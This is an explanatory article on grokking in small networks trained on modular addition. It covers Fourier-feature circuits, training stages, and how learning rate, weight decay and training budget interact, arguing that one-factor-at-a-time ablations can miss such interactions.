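# How training settings interact in grokking, and what one-factor-at-a-time ablations miss

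## What are grokking, Fourier features and clean-up, and what does an ablation vary?

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early, stays near chance on unseen examples for a long stretch of further training, and then learns to answer those correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022), after training small networks on arithmetic tables. To find out what causes the delay, researchers usually change one property of the training setup and keep the rest fixed. Four of those properties are numbers: how much data the network trains on, how strongly training pulls its weights towards zero, how large each training step is, and how wide the network is. The effect of each depends on the others, so a comparison that changes only one can mislead.

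### Modular addition

The usual task is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. With modulus p = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 gives 9 − 7 = 2. There are 7 × 7 = 49 ordered pairs, and the table below includes all of them. The 29 answers shown are training examples, and the 20 question marks are examples held out for testing the network.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
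|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 6 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 6 | ? | ? | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 6 | ? | 1 | 2 | ? |
| **5** | ? | 6 | ? | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **6** | 6 | ? | 1 | ? | 3 | ? | ? |

The network has to fill in the blanks, and nothing in its input marks the symbols as numbers. Each residue (a number from 0 to p − 1) is a separate token, so the network can learn how 3 and 4 are related only from the equations they appear in.

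Papers differ on whether a + b and b + a count as one example or two. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) counts them as one in its simplest setting, which would leave 28 examples for p = 7. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) uses 529 ordered pairs modulo 23 in one experiment and 4,753 unordered pairs modulo 97 in another. With ordered pairs, the training set can contain a held-out question with its two numbers swapped, as it does for 5 + 4 in the table above. The same percentage of training data can therefore carry different amounts of information.

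A small run in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) shows the typical training curve. The run used modulus 17 and trained on 158 of the 289 pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 400 weight updates. Held-out accuracy passed 50% only after about 7,000 updates and 90% after about 10,500, roughly 26 times as many as the network needed to fit the training data. The run used one random seed, and its starting weights were five times the standard size, which makes a network memorise first.

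The best-known grokking curve, from Power and colleagues, shows a much longer delay. They trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted the training half in under 1,000 updates, but generalised very little until 100,000 and came close to perfect held-out accuracy only near a million. They turned off weight decay for that run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

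### Labels for the outcome of a run

Many runs never grok, and experimenters sort them by outcome. Liu and colleagues use four labels; Pracher and colleagues add forgetting.

| Label | Training examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The network fits them | It gets them right at nearly the same time |
| Grokking | The network fits them | It gets them right much later |
| Memorisation | The network fits them | It still fails when the run stops |
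| Confusion, or no fitting | The network never fits them | It fails |
| Forgetting | The network fits them, then loses the fit | No condition |

The labels depend on numerical thresholds. Liu and colleagues count a set of examples as fitted if the network's accuracy on it passes 90% within 100,000 updates. They call a run grokking if the network fits the held-out set more than 1,000 updates after the training set, and comprehension if the gap is shorter. Pracher and colleagues also use 90%, but they measure accuracy at the end of 24,000 updates and call both outcomes "grokking". One of their forgetting runs peaked at 94.8% training accuracy and ended at 20.4%. Liu and colleagues would classify such a run as memorisation if it never generalised, because they consider only when accuracy first reaches the threshold.

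The update budget, the number of updates after which the experimenter stops a run and labels it, matters at least as much. The division run of Power and colleagues, the most famous example of grokking, had barely begun to generalise at 100,000 updates, so it counts as memorisation under the criteria of Liu and colleagues.

Some labels on a published map are assumed without a run. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) sweeps over learning rate and weight decay. After two confusion results in a row at one learning rate, it labels the remaining weight-decay values at that rate as confusion too, without running them.

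### Adding on a circle

A network that answers held-out questions correctly can't be relying only on memorized answers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer (a small relative of the networks behind language models). The network had learned addition modulo 113, and they found that it adds by rotation.

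Put the p residues on a circle, with residue a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency: it sets how often the residues go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p − 1. The network's first layer, the embedding, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The middle layers combine these four values according to the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

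and its companion for the sine. The result is the point on the circle where the sum lands. A sum larger than p simply goes past the full turn, which is exactly what the modulus requires. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score that grows with cos(w(a + b − c)), and this cosine is largest when c is the correct residue.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, the residues 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90, so the correct answer leads by only 0.38. With k = 2, the residues follow one another in a different order round the circle. Adding these scores to the first set raises the total for 2 to 2.00 and lowers the next-highest totals, still those for 1 and 3, to 0.40. With p = 113 and k = 1, the next-highest score would be above 0.998, so a network with one frequency would have almost no margin. A handful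 of frequencies solves the problem, because their waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

These periodic patterns over the residues are the Fourier features. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of the five matching cosines explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Deleting any one of the five from the output raised the loss (the error that training reduces), while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence about how the finished network computes. It is stronger than a picture of periodic weights because the deletions test whether the network uses the pattern.

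The same features appear in simpler networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. Each unit settled on a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies that exist for that modulus. The weights can also be written by hand, without training. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives a cosine formula for them and reports 100% accuracy once the network is wide enough. Why training arrives at such weights is a separate and contested question.

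### Memorisation, circuit formation, clean-up

The idea of a clean-up stage comes from the same experiment on addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Training was full-batch, so each epoch was one update that used the whole training set. Once they knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they computed two quantities at earlier stages of training.

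Restricted loss is the error after keeping only the five frequencies and a constant in the network's output. It measures how well the general solution already works on its own. Excluded loss is the error on the training set after removing the five frequencies. Removing them barely changes the error if the network has memorised its examples, but raises it if the network computes the answers on the circle. The other two measures tracked were the sum of the squared weights and how far the weights had concentrated on a few frequencies.

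During memorisation, which lasted until about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its examples without the five frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, training loss and test loss changed little, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. Nanda and colleagues called this stage circuit formation, where a circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation. During clean-up, from 9,400 to 14,000, test loss suddenly dropped, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, and the weights became much sparser in frequency. They argue that the circular solution does the same job as the memorised one with smaller weights, so weight decay removes the memorised part.

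The visible drop in test loss thus came after the network had built most of the general solution. This timing is well documented for this network, and Nanda and colleagues report similar results for others. Whether weight decay causes clean-up is still disputed, and the evidence for it is thinner. The weights shrank during clean-up, and in further runs less decay meant a longer delay and no regularisation at all meant no grokking. But the division run of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, so not every setup requires it. He and colleagues also describe three stages, but theirs are memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which decay prunes what is left of the memorised solution and refines the features.

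### The four settings

The dataset fraction D is the number of training examples divided by the number of possible examples. It is 0.59 in the table above, and Nanda and colleagues used 0.30.

The learning rate η, or step size, scales how far the weights move at each update. The optimiser (the rule that changes the weights) computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

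The width H is the number of units in a hidden layer. In a transformer, "width" can also mean the length of the vector that represents each token. The network of Nanda and colleagues had 512 hidden units and represented each token as a vector of 128 numbers. When Power and colleagues give a width of 128, they mean the length of this vector.

Weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero at each update, and it comes in two forms. Write θ for a weight and g for its gradient. Coupled decay adds the pull to the gradient:

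θ ← θ − η(g + λθ)

Under plain gradient descent this multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ before the ordinary step. Adam, the most common optimiser in this field, behaves differently, because it divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Coupled decay goes through the same division, and weights with large gradients decay less. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of coupled λ can reproduce uniform decay in such an optimiser. They proposed AdamW, which applies the decay separately:

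θ ← θ − η · (Adam's step) − ηλθ

Their original version leaves η out of the last term. The version above, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as standard, includes it.

A value of λ therefore means little without the optimiser and the learning rate. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with λ = 1 and η = 0.001, so weight decay shrank the weights by a thousandth at each update. Pracher and colleagues used plain gradient descent with coupled decay in one of their grokking runs, with λ ≈ 0.00012 and η ≈ 2.4. The two values of λ differ by a factor of more than 8,000, but the shrinkage per update differs by a factor of less than 4.

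### What an ablation varies

"Ablation" here can mean removing a component from a trained network, as Nanda and colleagues did when they deleted frequencies. It can also mean changing the training setup and training a new network from scratch, which is where the problem of joint effects arises.

Such experiments are artificial, mostly because of the task. The dataset is tiny, with only 12,769 possible questions modulo 113, and every label is correct. The network sees the same few thousand examples tens of thousands of times, often all in a single batch. Weight decay is strong, with λ = 1 common in grokking work against a typical 0.1 for large language models. The models are also small; the one Power and colleagues used had about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings.

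*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) calls modular addition "a standard testbed for toy interpretability research". Nobody needs a neural network to add modulo 113, so the value of studying the task depends on whether the mechanisms found there would also appear in other networks. Nanda and colleagues were cautious about this, noting that larger models use more circuits on harder tasks and that their own measures apply only to this task.

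Some of the later evidence is encouraging. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images of digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect is weaker and the setup somewhat unusual. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network still groks and still builds periodic features when the residues are pictures. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reviews the finding that large language models also represent numbers on several circles at once.

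Such findings show that a mechanism also appears in other setups, but not which features of the original setup it needed. Finding that out requires changing the setup deliberately, as *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) does. Earlier studies had found modular addition concentrated in small circuits, but all of them had trained their networks with similar learning rules. Under other rules, the same periodic computation appeared in circuits that ranged from concentrated to almost fully spread out. The concentration therefore depended partly on the training procedure, and the task did not require it.

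Power and colleagues ran the first ablations of this kind in 2022, on a table of permutations, with a budget of 100,000 updates. Adding weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes. Generalisation also required a learning rate within a window of about one order of magnitude. In that comparison, however, they tried higher and lower learning rates only with plain Adam, and weight decay only at the standard learning rate, so we can't tell from it whether weight decay changes the window's position or width.

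## What is an interaction, and why can changing one factor at a time miss it?

Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Measuring a setting's effect takes two runs, one at each of two levels. Detecting an interaction requires measuring that effect at two levels of the other setting, so it takes at least four runs. The comparison by Power and colleagues included only three of the four combinations.

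Suppose the learning rate and weight decay each take one of two levels, low (0) or high (1). We write y for the outcome of a run, with the learning rate's level as the first subscript and the weight decay's as the second.

| | Low weight decay | High weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| **Low learning rate** | y00 | y01 |
| **High learning rate** | y10 | y11 |

Raising the learning rate changes the outcome by y10 − y00 if weight decay is low and by y11 − y01 if it is high. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives the interaction contrast:

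y11 − y10 − y01 + y00

If the contrast is zero, the learning rate has the same effect at both levels of weight decay, and weight decay has the same effect at both learning rates. Someone who has run every cell except y11, and who assumes that the two effects add up, will predict y10 + y01 − y00 for the missing cell. The contrast is also the amount by which the real outcome differs from that prediction.

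A one-factor ablation of two settings always leaves one of the four cells empty, y11 if it starts from the low baseline and y00 if it starts from the high one. The contrast needs all four cells, so the ablation cannot measure it, even with more random seeds for the other three. With more settings, more combinations go untested. Four settings at two levels each have 16 combinations, and a one-factor ablation covers five of them. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends one-factor sweeps as a starting point that needs few runs, but warns that they cannot reveal a method whose advantage depends on a particular combination of two factors.

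### Both needed, either suffices

Let the outcome be 1 if the network groks before the experimenter stops the run and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that grokking needs both a high learning rate and high weight decay:

| Both needed | Low weight decay | High weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| **Low learning rate** | 0 | 0 |
| **High learning rate** | 0 | 1 |

The contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Suppose an experimenter starts from the low baseline and raises the learning rate, then restores it and raises weight decay. Grokking doesn't occur either time, so neither setting seems to matter. A colleague starts from the high baseline and lowers the learning rate, then restores it and lowers weight decay. Grokking disappears both times, so each setting seems to account for the whole effect. Both ran their experiments correctly, and two of their three cells are the same, the ones with one setting high and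 the other low.

Now suppose that either setting is enough on its own:

| Either suffices | Low weight decay | High weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| **Low learning rate** | 0 | 1 |
| **High learning rate** | 1 | 1 |

The contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. From the high baseline, lowering one setting changes nothing because the other is still enough to produce grokking. The experimenter concludes that neither setting matters, although lowering both would have prevented grokking. From the low baseline, raising either setting produces grokking, so each seems fully responsible for it.

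| | Start low, raise one setting | Start high, lower one setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Both needed** | Neither seems to matter | Each seems to account for everything |
| **Either suffices** | Each seems to account for everything | Neither seems to matter |

The result of an ablation therefore depends on the baseline as much as on the network. A null result is especially hard to interpret because the setting may be irrelevant, another setting may do the same job, or the setting may only have an effect in combination with one that the baseline lacks. Many published ablations start from a setup that works and remove one part at a time, a design that Krishnamachari calls "leave-one-out". Removing a part this way shows no effect if another part can do the same job.

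His "add-one-in" design starts from the bare baseline and adds parts one at a time, keeping each one. It reaches both corners of the table, but by only one route. The setting added last gets all the credit if both are needed, and the one added first gets it if either suffices. Reversing the order moves the credit to the other setting, though nothing about the networks has changed.

### The same runs on three scales

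Experimenters often record when a network groks as well as whether it does, and the interaction then depends on how they express that time. Suppose that a network groks once it has undergone a fixed amount of decay. Each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, so T updates amount to a decay time of ηλT. If grokking arrives at decay time c, then

T = c/(ηλ)

Under this rule, if the baseline run takes 100,000 updates, doubling either the learning rate or weight decay alone reduces that to 50,000, and doubling both reduces it to 25,000. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real networks follow the rule.

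| Scale | Baseline | η doubled | λ doubled | Both doubled | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (thousands of updates) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Speed (1/T, per million updates) | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Logarithm of time (base 2) | 6.64 | 5.64 | 5.64 | 4.64 | 0 |

Measured in updates, the two settings look partly redundant, because each doubling alone saves 50 thousand updates but both together save only 75 thousand. Measured as speed, they seem to reinforce each other, because each doubling alone adds 10 but both together add 30. On a log scale they don't interact, because log T = log c − log η − log λ, so each doubling subtracts the same amount whatever the other setting is.

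Loftus (1978) discussed this problem in psychology in *On interpretation of interactions*. Some experiments measure the probability of a response to learn about something unseen, such as memory. He argued that researchers must specify how the measured probability maps onto the unseen quantity before they can draw meaningful conclusions.

Medical data show that the choice of scale can reverse the sign of an interaction. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use lung cancer rates from a 1986 study of smoking and asbestos. The risk was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If the two effects added, the risk with both would be 1.50%. The actual risk is about 3 percentage points higher, so the contrast is positive and the exposures reinforce each other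 on this scale. If the effects multiplied, the risk with both would be about 5.3%. The actual risk is lower than that, so the contrast in logarithms is negative.

The right scale depends on the question. Someone counting sick workers needs percentages, while someone paying for computing time needs the number of updates. A researcher who suspects that the two settings act only through their product should use logarithms. A claim that two settings "interact" or "act independently" is incomplete without the scale.

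Taking logarithms doesn't remove every interaction. Krishnamachari's running example compares two ways of scheduling jobs on a simulated computer: in order of arrival, or with the shortest remaining job first. Putting the shortest job first cut the average completion time by 6 units (63%) under light load and by 71 units (92%) under heavy load, so the benefit grew with load on both the original and logarithmic scales. A more contrived rescaling could still make the two effects equal, because putting the shortest job first was faster at both loads.

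### Crossovers

Rescaling the outcome cannot remove an interaction in which an effect changes sign. Suppose that doubling the learning rate cuts the time to grok from 100 to 50 at low weight decay, but lengthens it from 50 to 80 at high weight decay because training becomes unstable. Any scale that rises with time preserves which of two runs is slower, so the effect of doubling the learning rate stays negative at low weight decay and positive at high weight decay. A scale that falls with time, such as speed, reverses both signs. The two effects have opposite signs on either kind of scale, so the difference between them cannot be zero.

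This is a crossover interaction, the most damaging kind for a one-factor ablation because it can lead researchers to adopt a change that makes things worse. Without a crossover, they may misjudge the size of an effect at other settings or miss it altogether.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) plotted older data on how well fruit-fly larvae of different genetic types survived at three temperatures. A few types did badly at all three, but many of the curves crossed, so the ranking changed with temperature. He also pointed out that if two curves cross at a moderate temperature and nearly all the flies live at colder temperatures, one type will look consistently better and the interaction will look small. A sweep over learning rates can miss an interaction in the same way if all its values lie on one side of a crossing.

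### Thresholds

A threshold can turn a smooth effect into an all-or-nothing one. For example, we can label each of the four runs from the earlier formula, with grokking times of 100, 50, 50 and 25 thousand updates, by whether it groks within the update budget.

| Update budget | Baseline | η doubled | λ doubled | Both doubled | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 thousand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither matters |
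| 40 thousand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both needed |
| 60 thousand | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Either suffices |
| 120 thousand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither matters |

A single rule with no interaction on a log scale produces both patterns, whose contrasts are 1 and −1. The patterns differ only because the experimenter stopped the runs at different times.

Rescaling the labels can't remove this contrast, because a label has only two values and changing the distance between them only multiplies the contrast. The experimenter has to go back to the recorded times, which give only a lower bound for a run that never grokked. *Buy three but get only two* describes the general ambiguity, in which an apparent interaction may come from two effects that add but are seen through a measure that responds unevenly to them.

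Held-out accuracy has a milder form of the problem. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists scales with a floor and a ceiling as one case where the choice of scale can make an interaction appear or disappear. Accuracy has a floor near chance level and a ceiling at 100%. If one setting raises accuracy from 60% to 95%, the next can add at most 5 points, however much it would have added on its own.

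Some thresholds may be properties of the network. If too little weight decay prevented grokking however long training lasted, "both needed" could correctly describe the network. Longer runs help distinguish such a threshold from an effect of the training budget. If the failed cells grok later, the budget created the pattern. If they don't, a real threshold becomes more plausible, though they might still grok with even more training.

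### How much of the effect is due to each cause?

After an ablation, we might naturally ask how much of the grokking is due to weight decay and how much to the learning rate. Some questions of this form have good answers. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and an electrical force. Each force produces its own component of the acceleration, so we can determine which contributes more.

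Lewontin argued that when causes interact, it makes no sense to ask how much each one contributed. If two men each lay bricks, we can divide the credit for the wall by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't divide the credit by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Similarly, grokking happens in only one cell of the "both needed" table, so we can't credit any part of it to the learning rate alone.

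Statisticians have a substitute, the analysis of variance, which measures how much of the variation across a population goes with variation in each factor. Lewontin objected that the result describes one particular population and may be a poor guide to how the causes work. Suppose the "both needed" table applies to 100 runs, of which 50 have high weight decay and 90 have a high learning rate, independently of each other, so that 45 have both and grok. Weight decay then accounts for 82% of the variance, the learning rate for 9% and their interaction for 9%. If the proportions are swapped, the learning rate accounts for 82%. In each case the setting that varied less looks unimportant, although no run groks without it.

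Lewontin also noted that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If weight decay and learning rate are each high in half the runs, a quarter of the runs grok and the variance is 0.19. If weight decay is fixed at its high level and only the learning rate varies, half the runs grok and the variance rises to 0.25.

Lewontin made an exception for additive effects, where each factor makes the same difference whatever the other's level, and the mix of the population no longer distorts the analysis. But he rejected the usual reasons for assuming additivity. For example, he argued that finding only a small interaction isn't enough, because a study over a narrow range usually underestimates the interaction over the full range. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples don't clearly separate a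 factor's effects from the factor itself as something measurable. Experiments on small networks largely avoid this problem because the experimenter sets η and λ directly and can run every combination, whereas human geneticists can't raise the same person in several environments.

The best reply to Lewontin accepts that a cause has no unique share of the outcome, but still measures the cause's strength. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines that strength as the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, against the same background. In the "both needed" table, raising the learning rate has a strength of 1 when weight decay is high and 0 when it is low. An experimenter can measure either value, but the learning rate has no single strength that holds at both levels of weight decay.

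Even without an interaction, which factor matters more also depends on the changes being compared. In Northcott's invented example, a farmer chooses between better fertiliser and a better breed of plant. With one pair of upgrades, fertiliser adds 7.5 units of height and breed adds 2.5, while with another pair they add 3 and 5. Similarly, we can't say whether weight decay matters more than the learning rate without specifying how much each one changes.

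Strengths of this kind don't have to add up to the total effect. In *Weighted Explanations in History*, Northcott (2008) uses the example of Waterloo, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. Each army then has a strength of 1, so the strengths add up to 2 for one victory. If either army could have won alone, each would have a strength of 0, and the strengths would add up to 0. Northcott regards such totals as part of what interaction means. He and Lewontin disagree about whether it makes sense to assign numbers to the causes of a single event, but neither offers a single correct way to divide the credit.

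Calculating shares that add up to 100% requires assuming a rule for splitting the joint part. On the lung cancer figures, and assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone, about 85% of the cases among workers with both exposures would not have occurred without smoking, and about 79% would not have occurred without asbestos. Those figures total 164%. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume that two active causes split the responsibility equally, which gives smoking 52%, asbestos 46% and background causes 3%, after rounding. The same rule gives a 50–50 split both when a case needed the two exposures together and when either would have been enough, so the shares can't be used to distinguish those patterns.

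Averaging over the other settings can also miss an interaction. The main effect of a setting is its effect averaged over the levels of the others, and with equal weights it is 0.5 for each setting in both of the grokking tables. The main effects therefore can't distinguish the tables, but the contrast can, since it is 1 in one table and −1 in the other. A main effect is still well defined if the experimenter states what it averages over. *Diversity and its causes* raises the question of whether the standard distribution in genetics should be uniform, suited to the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. A hyperparameter sweep has no natural population, so its averages describe the grid that the experimenter chose.

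Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) report averages of this kind for language models in *Mind the instructions*. They varied model size, the number of examples in the prompt, the wording of the instructions and several other factors, and tested all 1,536 combinations on the same 600 questions. For each factor, they estimated the average change in accuracy across all setups and counted its two-way and three-way interactions with other factors. The instructions for the target question had by far the largest effect on the models' behaviour, and that effect also varied the most across setups.

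## How do learning rate and weight decay jointly decide whether and when a network groks?

Liu and colleagues made the first maps of grokking over two training settings in 2022. In their toy network, an embedding gave each symbol a single number, and a decoder turned the combination of two such numbers into an answer. They trained the embedding without weight decay and the decoder with AdamW, varying the decoder's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01 and its weight decay from 0 up to 10 or 20, depending on the loss function. One task was ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 9, with 45 pairs for training and 10 held out. The other was combining two permutations of three objects, with 24 pairs for training and 12 held out.

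In Liu and colleagues' grid search, the runs that generalised lay between memorisation and confusion, and those that generalised late lay next to memorisation. They interpreted this as a competition in which the decoder can fit the examples before the embedding becomes organised, and concluded that tuning can remove the delay. They located the borders between these outcomes through the grid search, while their theory dealt mainly with the amount of data. In 2026 Pracher and colleagues derived formulas for the borders and compared them with results from much larger grids.

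### From leftover error to a slow clock

Weight decay prevents a network from matching its targets exactly. Suppose the target is 1 for the correct residue and 0 for all the others. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so a network that outputs 0.9 for the correct residue can still score 100%. The missing 0.1 is a residual error, and its gradient keeps acting on the weights after training accuracy has stopped changing.

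How much is missing depends on the neural tangent kernel. When training corrects one output, it changes weights that other outputs share, so those outputs move too. The kernel records the size of this effect for every pair of outputs. Its strength along a pattern of outputs measures how easily the network can produce that pattern. A pattern is easy if a small change in the weights moves all the outputs in the right proportions. A network whose kernel stays fixed behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and a changing kernel means that the features are changing.

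Write K for the strength along one pattern, scaled by the constant that the loss uses for averaging. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, Pracher and colleagues prove that, with a fixed kernel, the share of the pattern missing from the output settles at

2λ/(K + 2λ)

The network fails to fit 1% of a pattern when K is 198 times λ, 10% when K is 18 times λ, and half when K is twice λ. The largest shortfall is therefore in the patterns that its current features represent worst.

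Over a longer time the kernel does change, and the residual error is what drives it. In modular addition the useful patterns are Fourier features, so Pracher and colleagues follow a single one. The error strengthens the kernel along that pattern while weight decay weakens it. If the error settles quickly compared with the kernel, each update changes K by about

2ηλ · [q/(K + 2λ) − K]

Here q combines the size of the target pattern with how strongly the error feeds back into the kernel. Pracher and colleagues assume this feedback is positive and roughly constant. They chose the positive sign because it matches the growth they observed, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

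Weight decay appears in front of both terms. It shrinks the kernel, but it also creates the error that makes the kernel grow, so both processes run at a pace of ηλ per update. After s updates, the progress depends on

τ = ηλs

which is the decay time. A weight that receives no push from the data keeps about e^(−τ) of its size. A decay time of 0.69 halves it, and one of 2.3 leaves a tenth.

The network gets a held-out example right once the correct output scores higher than every other output. If most held-out examples become correct at about the same value of K, accuracy jumps even though K rises smoothly, so the jump doesn't require a sudden change inside the network. Pracher and colleagues replace these individual switching points with one threshold, the strength K must reach for the network to generalise.

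### Four boundaries

The equation for K accounts for two ways of failing to grok. In one, the run stops before it has decayed long enough to reach the threshold. When weight decay is weak, the λ inside the brackets hardly matters, so ηλT must reach a minimum value, where T is the update budget. This boundary is a straight line on a map with logarithmic axes, and halving the learning rate along it requires doubling the weight decay.

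Growth can also stall, because the bracket reaches zero at K = √(q + λ²) − λ. This ceiling falls as λ rises, and once it is at or below the threshold, a larger learning rate or a longer run can't make the network grok. When λ is just below that cutoff, the network can still grok, but K grows slowly as it nears the threshold, so the learning rate needed to grok within a fixed training budget rises steeply.

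Even stronger decay makes the outputs fall so far short of their targets that the network gets its training examples wrong. Pracher and colleagues treat this cutoff as a function of λ alone because they assume that the strength of the fitted patterns varies little with the learning rate.

The last limit is on the step size. With a fixed kernel, one update corrects a fraction η(K + 2λ) of the error along a pattern. If that fraction is above 2, the update overshoots by more than the original error, so the error grows. Stability therefore requires η < 2/(K + 2λ) for the strongest pattern. Weight decay barely changes this limit. At the values fitted to the first grid below, raising λ from near zero to the point where fitting fails lowers it only from 18.9 to 18.6.

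| Requirement for grokking | Depends on | Fitted position | Typical result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough decay time | The product ηλT | ηλT ≈ 2.6 | Memorisation |
| A feature that can grow far enough | λ | λ ≈ 0.00070 | Memorisation |
| Training examples still fitted | λ | λ ≈ 0.00084 | Forgetting or no fitting |
| Stable updates | η, almost alone | η ≈ 18.9 | No fitting |

### The two grids

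The positions in the table come from a grid of 84 learning rates, from 0.1 to 100, and 90 weight decays, from 0.000005 to 0.002, or 7,560 networks. Each had one hidden layer of 256 units and learned addition modulo 23 from 368 of the 529 ordered pairs. Pracher and colleagues used plain gradient descent with coupled weight decay and stopped every run after 24,000 updates. A second grid, of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays, contained 1,890 small one-block transformers, each trained for up to 60,000 updates.

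Within each grid, every network had the same random seed and training examples. The grids can show that outcomes vary regularly with the two settings, but not how far a border would move with different starting weights or a different split of the data.

Pracher and colleagues give one example of each outcome from the first grid. Multiplying the settings by 24,000 gives the final decay times.

| Outcome | η | λ | Final decay time |
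|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0.87 | 0.0000329 | 0.69 |
| Grokking | 2.36 | 0.000118 | 6.7 |
| Forgetting | 1.43 | 0.00125 | 43 |
| No fitting | 28.7 | 0.000190 | 131 |

The grokking run first reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 8,300, after a decay time of 2.3. If the memorising run needed the same decay time, it would reach 90% after about 81,000 updates, more than three times its budget. It may therefore have failed to grok only because training stopped too early. The other two runs had far more decay time than the grokking run and still failed, one because λ was above both cutoffs and the other because η was above the stability limit.

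The plotted curves make the agreement between the theory and the map look more impressive than it is, because the theory determined only the curves' shapes, and their positions came from the data. For the decay-time boundary, Pracher and colleagues fitted four numbers to 53 points on the observed border. The growth cutoff followed from those numbers without a separate fit. They positioned the fitting cutoff and the stability limit to match the observed borders, and also fitted a simple inverse curve, η = 0.000109/λ, to the 34 border points with weaker decay.

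The fitted numbers can't be literal measurements of the kernel. If they were, K would grow by only 0.03% between the start of the slow stage and grokking, about 25 times slower than the one-pattern equation predicts. K would also be about 0.93, and by the theory's own stability formula, a network with that value would become unstable at learning rates above about 2.2, yet the example run grokked at 2.36. Pracher and colleagues describe the numbers as effective coordinates, useful for testing how the crossing time depends on learning rate and weight decay but not for measuring how much the kernel grew.

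The product rule is also only approximate. If the required learning rate were exactly inversely proportional to λ, it would fall by a factor of 10 between λ = 0.00002 and λ = 0.0002. The slope of the observed border corresponds to a factor of nearly 15, and the slope of the fitted theoretical curve corresponds to a factor of 8. The observed border is therefore close to a line of constant decay time, but stronger weight decay lowered the required learning rate somewhat more than the product rule implies.

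The times at which networks generalised give a better test, because Pracher and colleagues didn't fit the slope. Among the runs that had grokked by the end, the update at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% rose in proportion to 1/(ηλ). The transformers showed the same pattern for the first crossing of 80%, at a median decay time of 0.92. The scaling held there even though the transformers' biases, attention and normalisation violate the assumptions behind the proof. Leaving out runs that hadn't grokked by the end removes the slowest ones, which could make the relation look tidier than it is.

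### Two laboratories and one network

If two laboratories train the network of the first grid for 24,000 updates, one with a learning rate of 1 and the other with a learning rate of 5, they will disagree about the smallest weight decay that produces grokking. According to the fitted inverse curve, the first will find 0.00011 and the second 0.000022. Both sweeps are correct, and the fivefold difference comes entirely from the learning rate, which neither laboratory varied. A third laboratory that used a learning rate of 1 but trained five times as long should find the same value as the second.

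Their results for individual settings will conflict too. The table gives the final decay time and the outcome the fitted boundary predicts, which requires a decay time of about 2.6.

| | λ = 0.00005 | λ = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 1.2, memorisation | 4.8, grokking |
| **η = 5** | 6.0, grokking | 24, grokking |

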